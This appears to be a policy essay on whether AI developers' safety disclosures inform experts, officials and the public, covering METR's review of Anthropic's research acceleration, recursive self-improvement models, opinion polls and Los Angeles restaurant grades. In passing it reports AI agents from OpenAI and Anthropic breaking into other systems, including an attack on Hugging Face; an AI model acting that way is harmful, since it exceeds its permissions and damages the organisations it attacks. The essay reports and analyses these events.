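Anthropic proposed part of such a system in July 2025. It wanted Congress or the states to require the largest developers to publish a system card for each new model and a secure development framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Companies could redact sensitive material, but lying about whether they were following their frameworks would be illegal. To exempt small companies, Anthropic suggested thresholds such as $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment.

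The proposal would make it harder for a developer to release a powerful model with only a table of scores. It would also expose developers to legal action for false statements, especially if employees reported them. But developers would still assess themselves. SB 53 has a similar design, and Anthropic supported it before it passed. By promising embedded evaluators in September 2026, Anthropic accepted a kind of outside scrutiny that its earlier proposal had not required.

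Confidential reports are also useful only if the officials who receive them can understand and act on them. California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists, according to Jenner & Block, but even a skilled team needs complete answers from developers. The public cannot tell whether officials have overlooked a serious warning in a report that only they can read. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, without identifying the companies. The summary could show how many incidents developers reported to the state but never announced.

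## Whether disclosure has informed experts and officials

If disclosure has informed experts, their forecasts should have become more accurate, they should disagree less, and they should be finding mistakes in developers' claims. If it has informed officials, they should have made some decisions differently. So far, the evidence is strongest that experts are finding mistakes and weakest that their forecasts have improved.

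### Forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's answers from late 2025. The median expert expected the best model in 2026 to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming tasks, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

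The hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while experts had expected about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, including MMLU.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than 80% of the increase the median expert expected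 over eight months came in less than three weeks. The median expert's prediction implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the rate METR had suggested, it would pass six hours by the end of the year.

Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally for eight weeks before the survey opened, and the model's test results would probably have helped the panel with this question. But the surveys can't show whether internal disclosures make forecasts more accurate in general. Panelists answered before OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed internal figures, and the published results aren't broken down by which internal data panelists had seen. A fair test would give the disclosures to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare the two groups' errors once the questions resolve.

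There is better evidence that internal data changes experts' minds. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its researchers for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Many readers came to expect faster progress, though thezvi changed his view little because developers had already been saying much the same.

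METR's estimate also used data that was not in any public benchmark table. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, while METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Later results are needed to show whether the people who changed their minds are now closer to the truth.

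### Mistakes that reviewers found

Reviewers with confidential access have corrected claims that other readers could not check. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report stated that AI had considerably sped up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, although it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

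METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. However, METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The numbers hardly differ, but the public wording turned an uncertain estimate into a plain "not yet", so a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the models might have crossed the threshold.

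METR also discounted some evidence of faster progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had made a related objection to Anthropic's February survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

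### The dispute over compounding research

Experts still disagree widely about where AI is heading. In the spring 2026 survey, the institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounts for roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

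Views have converged somewhat. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. But many new models came out between the two surveys, so the increase could have happened without any internal disclosures.

More disclosure has not settled whether AI's help with AI research compounds, with each better model making the next improvement come sooner, but it has given both sides new evidence. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 essay by the futurist Ramez Naam, argues that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The essay relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Their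 80% time horizon, the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, was about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period since January.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, implied an 80% horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026, or 44 times the figure from OpenAI's records. Yet the group, Naam notes, still considers the scenario roughly right and says events are following it more closely than it expected. Public benchmarks support the group's view better than OpenAI's records do.

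Some of this gap arises because METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may be up to 10 times as fast. Naam acknowledges this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, but he uses newer data to estimate OpenAI's internal horizon at 16 minutes and Google's at nine. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 33 times as long as OpenAI's, so even a tenfold adjustment would leave a roughly threefold gap. His comparison has another weakness, because the success rate can stay flat as models improve if researchers give their agents harder tasks.

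Readers disagree just as much about what Anthropic's figures on Claude's share of its research mean. Naam stresses that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the same trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both views fit the figures, which show how far automation has gone but don't measure how difficult the remaining steps are.

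Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what it would take to decide the question. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computation stop growing. In their model, this requires

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computation to reach the same capability. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

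Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They take c to be about 6.5 from Epoch AI's data. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, so each ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so the product is roughly 0.6.

They therefore agree with Naam that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but they put it much closer. On their figures it would have to be 1.7 times stronger, and they think it has been strengthening. Both conclusions are fragile. The table keeps c at 6.5 and changes only the two growth rates:

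| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed from each ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | about 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | about 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | about 32% |

Published estimates of efficiency growth go as high as 10 times a year, and at that rate the estimated 9% would already be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computation used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, the true gain is below 9%.

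Better estimates would need data that developers mostly keep private:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company;
- how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and running AI models;
- what share of technical advances AI produced.

METR saw much of this kind of data at Anthropic. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzed the data, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

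According to Naam, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas instead attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. This does not contradict METR's finding about training computation, because companies also spend money on researchers and experiments. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the economists' finding that each unit of AI progress has become more expensive, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find.

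A doubling in speed also does not establish whether feedback has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that this can happen before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. Naam called the redactions irresponsible. Publishing the evidence would let more people test METR's conclusions, but it might not end the dispute, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret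 much of it. METR also changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail.

### Official decisions

Officials may need different information than researchers do. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should decide whose decisions a disclosure is meant to help, and that benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to policymakers. Both have an interest in the subject, since Wallace works for and Allison-Hope consults for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations. But incident reports give officials something more concrete to act on than benchmark results, because they can identify a victim, a harm and a company responsible.

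Disclosure likely informed Senator Josh Hawley's probe of OpenAI, which he opened in September 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's admission that its agents were responsible gave him a reason to investigate that company. California's lawsuit in November is clearer evidence that officials used disclosures, because the complaint cites OpenAI's own publications.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), although an official confirmed it only on 30 September. The disclosure may have changed what investigators asked, but it cannot have prompted the investigation. California's SB 53 was also law before any of the 2026 incidents.

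Disclosure has had less visible influence on the White House. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, after both his company and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents. The Indian Express reports that President Trump disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The White House accord followed the summer's disclosures, but it is voluntary, which is consistent with that preference for self-policing. Officials' choices do not show whether they believed the disclosures, because they can accept evidence of danger and still decide that the drawbacks of slowing down are too great.

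McCandlish acknowledged that policymakers struggle to judge the pace of AI because most of the research happens inside the companies. METR's full report to Anthropic was about 100 pages long before redactions, and thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. If Congress kept the full report confidential, it could examine the evidence without giving competitors the roadmap that McCandlish fears. A subpoena might still not produce everything Congress wanted, as California's complaint about OpenAI's answers suggests.

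## Whether disclosure improves public understanding

Officials can issue subpoenas and experts can spend weeks on one risk report, but most people learn about AI from the news, each other and the products they use. Anything useful in a system card therefore has to reach them indirectly.

### What there is to understand

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, treats awareness, use and knowledge separately from sentiment. The distinction matters because a person can be very worried about AI and still be badly informed about it.

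| | Meaning | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Having heard of an event | Have you heard that OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems? |
| Concern | Feeling worried | How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe? |
| Accurate knowledge | Believing true things | Could the public use the model that did most of the damage? |
| Telling developers apart | Recognising which developer is safer | Here is what two companies did before a release. Which took better precautions? |

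Most polls measure only awareness and concern. Experts disagree widely about the risk, so concern has no correct level, and a rise in it does not show that people have learned anything. Someone who worries less after reading Anthropic's argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely may have learned as much as someone who worries more after reading about the attack on Hugging Face.

A question in Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring what people know about AI. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots came first for 29%, robots and science fiction for 8%, and generative AI or large language models for 6%. The question measures association and has no right answer. Still, someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot may find it hard to picture the serious incidents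 reported in 2026, which involved agents working inside a developer's own test systems.

### From a technical document to a belief

A document informs a citizen only after several steps. The developer publishes it, a journalist or analyst explains it, and the citizen notices the explanation, understands it and changes a belief. Information can get lost at every step.

Few people will read a system card itself instead of an explanation of it. At 240 words a minute, an average-length card in Campsie and colleagues' collection takes over two hours to read, and the whole collection takes 33 hours. Specialist writers do some of this reading for others. Mowshowitz often writes book-length analyses of single cards, which Campsie and colleagues call unparalleled but also see as a sign of how difficult the documents have become. These analyses are very useful to reporters and policy advisers but too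 long for most other people.

News reports shorten the material much more. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers the Hugging Face attack in one sentence. That sentence is a fair summary for a general reader, but it leaves out the June alert and what METR found about the agents' motive, which both bear on how well OpenAI manages risk. Readers learn that AI agents can be dangerous, but little about whether OpenAI is more careful than others, so news coverage may raise concern without helping people compare developers.

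People who interpret disclosures for the public also make mistakes. Much of the coverage of GPT-6 Astra's launch compared two scores from different harnesses. Reports on opinion polls have similar problems. Common Dreams ran the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but the Politico poll it described asked people how large the risk was, not whether they were afraid. Of the 63%, 26 points came from people who thought the risk was "moderate".

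An invented example shows how quickly the audience shrinks. Suppose half of all adults see a news report about a system card. A third of them read past the headline, half of those understand the main finding, and a third of those change their minds. The share of adults who change their minds is then

1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 2.8%

This would be about seven million American adults, but pollsters could easily miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ between two polls, each poll needs about

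n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 50% to 52.8%, that is about 5,000 people in each poll, more than most of the polls on AI in 2026 included. An unchanged poll result therefore does not prove that a disclosure had no effect.

### Polls before and after the disclosures

Polls can show a change in opinion only if they repeat the same questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) is the best baseline because Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, less than three weeks before Hugging Face revealed the attack. A Bentley University and Gallup poll, covered in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, came out at the end of July. The September polls include Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times covered, and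 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which includes a comparison with 2023.

| Poll | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Bentley–Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | "Little changed" (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
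| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |

Opinion was already turning against AI before the summer. All of Pew's increase came before the disclosures, and the Bentley–Gallup increase probably did too, since those results appeared only about a week after OpenAI admitted its role. In May, 71% of Americans told Economist/YouGov pollsters that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Publication dates can also mislead, since *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) appeared on 29 October, but Pew had interviewed the participants in June.

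Quinnipiac's question gives the cleanest comparison of opinion before and after the disclosures, and the answers hardly changed. Reuters/Ipsos found a rise of three points between August and September. The September poll had 1,277 participants. If the August poll was about the same size, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. The August poll is also not a true baseline, because it came after OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the attack.

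Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to technical disclosures. Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Politico's pollsters began interviewing the next day, and CBS News, Reuters/Ipsos and The Economist had all finished their polls by 21 September, so the polls measured opinion during an unusual burst of news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but people could follow that simple story about company leaders without knowing anything in a system card.

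A dramatic warning does not always raise concern for long. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the two highest levels of concern. The next month, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question on 20 November, the share was 43%. Concern may have risen and faded between the two surveys, but the statement did not produce a lasting increase.

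By 2026, liberals had become much more concerned and conservatives had not. If both groups had learned the same facts and drawn the same conclusion, both would probably have become more concerned. Political loyalty is one likely explanation, because people judge a warning partly by who gives it and who rejects it. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But the size of the political divide depends on the question. In the ABC News and Washington Post poll covered in that article, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction. Politico found that 17% on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that views do not closely follow partisanship.

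### How the question changes the answer

Poll results varied much more with the wording of the question than they did over the summer. The three polls in the table were taken within a few weeks of each other, and all asked Americans about human extinction or survival.

| Poll | Date | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
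| Politico | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk, including 17% "almost certainly" |
| ABC News/Washington Post | October | Whether the growth of AI carries a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

People who think extinction is unlikely can still say they are concerned about it, because the outcome would be so terrible, but they would not say the risk is high. The change in results between September and October therefore does not show that 40% of Americans stopped worrying. For this reason, The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which gives Politico's figures for each level of risk, is more informative than a headline total.

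The same problem appeared in 2023. Eleven days after YouGov's April poll, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults, partly to replicate YouGov's work. An estimated 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. Both figures are far below the 46% who told YouGov they were concerned. Asking about probability over a fixed period at least lets people compare the answers with expert forecasts.

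General concern about AI also includes many worries unrelated to catastrophe, so someone who says that AI does more harm than good may be thinking of a nearby data centre. Gallup (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, up from 73% in 2025. According to Common Dreams, an Associated Press poll found that about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

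One answer in the ABC News/Washington Post poll does match what developers had disclosed. Among respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the largest share for any danger The Pulse of NH lists. AI agents had done this in July. But without an earlier poll for comparison, it is unclear how many people learned this from the news and how many would have answered the same way in June out of a general fear of hackers.

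The polls provide no evidence that people can tell safer developers from less safe ones, mainly because pollsters asked about companies as a group. Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Bentley University and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Pollsters could ask about each company separately, but the answers might mostly reflect how often a company appears in bad news, which would count against the companies that disclose the most.

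### Experiments with news about AI risk

Experiments can establish cause by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They tested the common criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from existing harms such as bias and misinformation.

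Each experiment divided participants into four groups. Three of the groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated statements about what AI might cause.

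| | Date in 2024 | Participants | Effect of existential-risk headlines on AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not measured in this form |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, +0.31 on a scale of 1 to 10 |

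The effects on the shorter scale are modest, at about 6% or 7% of its range, but fairly reliable, since they appeared in both studies. The effect on the longer scale is only about 3% of its range. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives. After a correction for this, the effect on the longer scale was no longer statistically significant.

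The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the 1-to-10 scale, just short of significance after the correction. In Study 3, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Every group in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Developers therefore have little reason to withhold information about catastrophic risk for fear of distracting the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individual readers but notes that such stories could still affect funding and regulators' attention.

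The experiments also show that a few headlines can shift a belief slightly, so the last step in getting information from a document to a citizen can work. However, Hoes and Gilardi made sure that participants saw the headlines, which news outlets cannot do. The participants came from the survey site Prolific and might read more carefully than most people. The ratings measured beliefs about danger, not whether participants had learned a fact. Hoes and Gilardi also used news about AI in general, not developers' own documents.

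### An experiment on developer disclosure

Neither the polls nor Hoes and Gilardi's experiments isolate the effect of developer disclosure. A better experiment would give people real material about two models from different developers, with the names removed. Researchers could divide the participants at random into four groups:

- one sees only the benchmark tables;
- one also gets the safety sections of both system cards;
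- one gets the tables and a one-page safety summary of each model in a common format;
- one gets the tables and a news article about each card.

Before the experiment, a panel of evaluators with confidential access would decide which developer had taken better precautions. Participants would then say which developer they thought had taken better precautions. They would also answer factual questions, such as whether either model had crossed a capability threshold, and separately say how worried they were. They would be asked again a month later to test what they remembered.

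By the earlier formula, detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in correct choices would take about 1,560 people per group, or 6,240 in all. The pairs should include some in which the less careful developer wrote the longer card. If readers consistently preferred the longer card, system cards would be promoting developers rather than helping readers judge how careful they are.

This experiment would measure comprehension and belief but not attention, because participants are paid to read. To measure attention, a chatbot company could show a safety summary to a random half of its new users and question both halves a few weeks later. Pollsters could also add factual questions to existing survey series. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), for example, surveyed about 1,300 Americans on AI in February and March and a similar number in June and July, so it has a baseline for later surveys.

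### What restaurant grades achieved

Researchers know more about disclosure in older industries than in AI. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing a letter grade for hygiene. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores and made customers respond to differences in hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not fully explain this fall, which suggests that restaurants became cleaner.

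According to the Transparency Policy Project, the county was already grading restaurants before it required them to display their grades. The requirement therefore mostly changed who could see the grades and when. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

Inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers, so some of the improvement in scores may not have been real. The hospital figures are a useful check, but other local events could have affected them too. If a large outbreak happened just before the cards appeared, admissions would have fallen afterwards even if the cards had no effect. Los Angeles may also have been an unusual success. According to the research grant's abstract on Grantome, earlier studies had found that consumer information had small or negligible effects on companies' behaviour.

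The Los Angeles cards had several advantages that AI disclosures mostly lack.

| Condition | Restaurant grades | AI disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One letter | Tens of thousands of words |
| Comparable | The same scale for every restaurant | Different tests, settings and thresholds |
| Visible at the moment of choice | In the window | In a separate document |
| From an outside inspector | Two or three unannounced inspections a year | Mostly the developer's own tests |
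| Useful to the person choosing | A cleaner meal | A tiny reduction in a risk that everyone shares |

Developers could make their disclosures somewhat easier for the public to understand. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have worked for decades on corporate sustainability reporting, want AI companies to cover standard topics, use consistent methods, and publish on a predictable schedule instead of in occasional blog posts. Concrete cases also help, and Allison-Hope and Wallace cite Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, which describes misuse such as a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Most readers can understand such a case more easily than a refusal rate, though they learn more from it about Anthropic's customers than about how carefully Anthropic tests its models.

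Campsie and colleagues tried to fit the most useful parts of each model's documents onto something the size of a Pokémon card. This would make the documents far easier to use, but only if the figures on the card mean the same thing for every model. If two developers ran different tests, the card can hide the difference and leave readers more confident than they should be.

A single safety grade would be riskier still. Researchers cannot yet measure catastrophic risk as directly as inspectors can see a dirty kitchen, so developers might learn to score well without becoming safer. Grades can also saturate, as benchmarks do. When 58% of restaurants had an A, there was a 49% chance that only one of two randomly chosen restaurants had one. When 83% had an A, the chance was 28%. If the restaurants really did become cleaner, the grading succeeded, but it also became less useful for choosing between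 them.

The amount of work inspection takes is another obstacle. Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. There are far fewer frontier models than restaurants, but each model takes much more work to inspect. The few outside evaluators now working inside AI companies are only a start.

### Which choice the information should serve

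About half of American adults use chatbots, including 44% who use ChatGPT and 24% who use Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many people could therefore switch to a safer developer if they knew which one it was, but they would have little personal reason to. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant gets all the benefit of a safer meal, while a user who leaves a careless AI developer gives up a preferred product and reduces the risk of catastrophe by an amount too small to notice. Customers may also be unable to boycott the most dangerous model because it is not for sale, as with the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

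People learn little about a developer's safety practices from using its chatbot. In an article for Choices, Jin and Leslie explain that restaurants in places with many tourists tended to have worse hygiene, because restaurants have less reason to build a good reputation when customers never return. People who use a chatbot every day do return, and they learn whether its answers are useful, but not whether its developer would stop a runaway agent.

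Large customers and employees have more influence than a single user, but most people have more say over catastrophic risk as voters than as users. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slow development. Knowing how Claude ranks against GPT would help voters judge such standards less than knowing how many serious incidents each developer had, who discovered them, how long the public waited to hear, and whether outside evaluators could publish without the company's approval. A regulator could require every developer to report these facts on the same one-page form.
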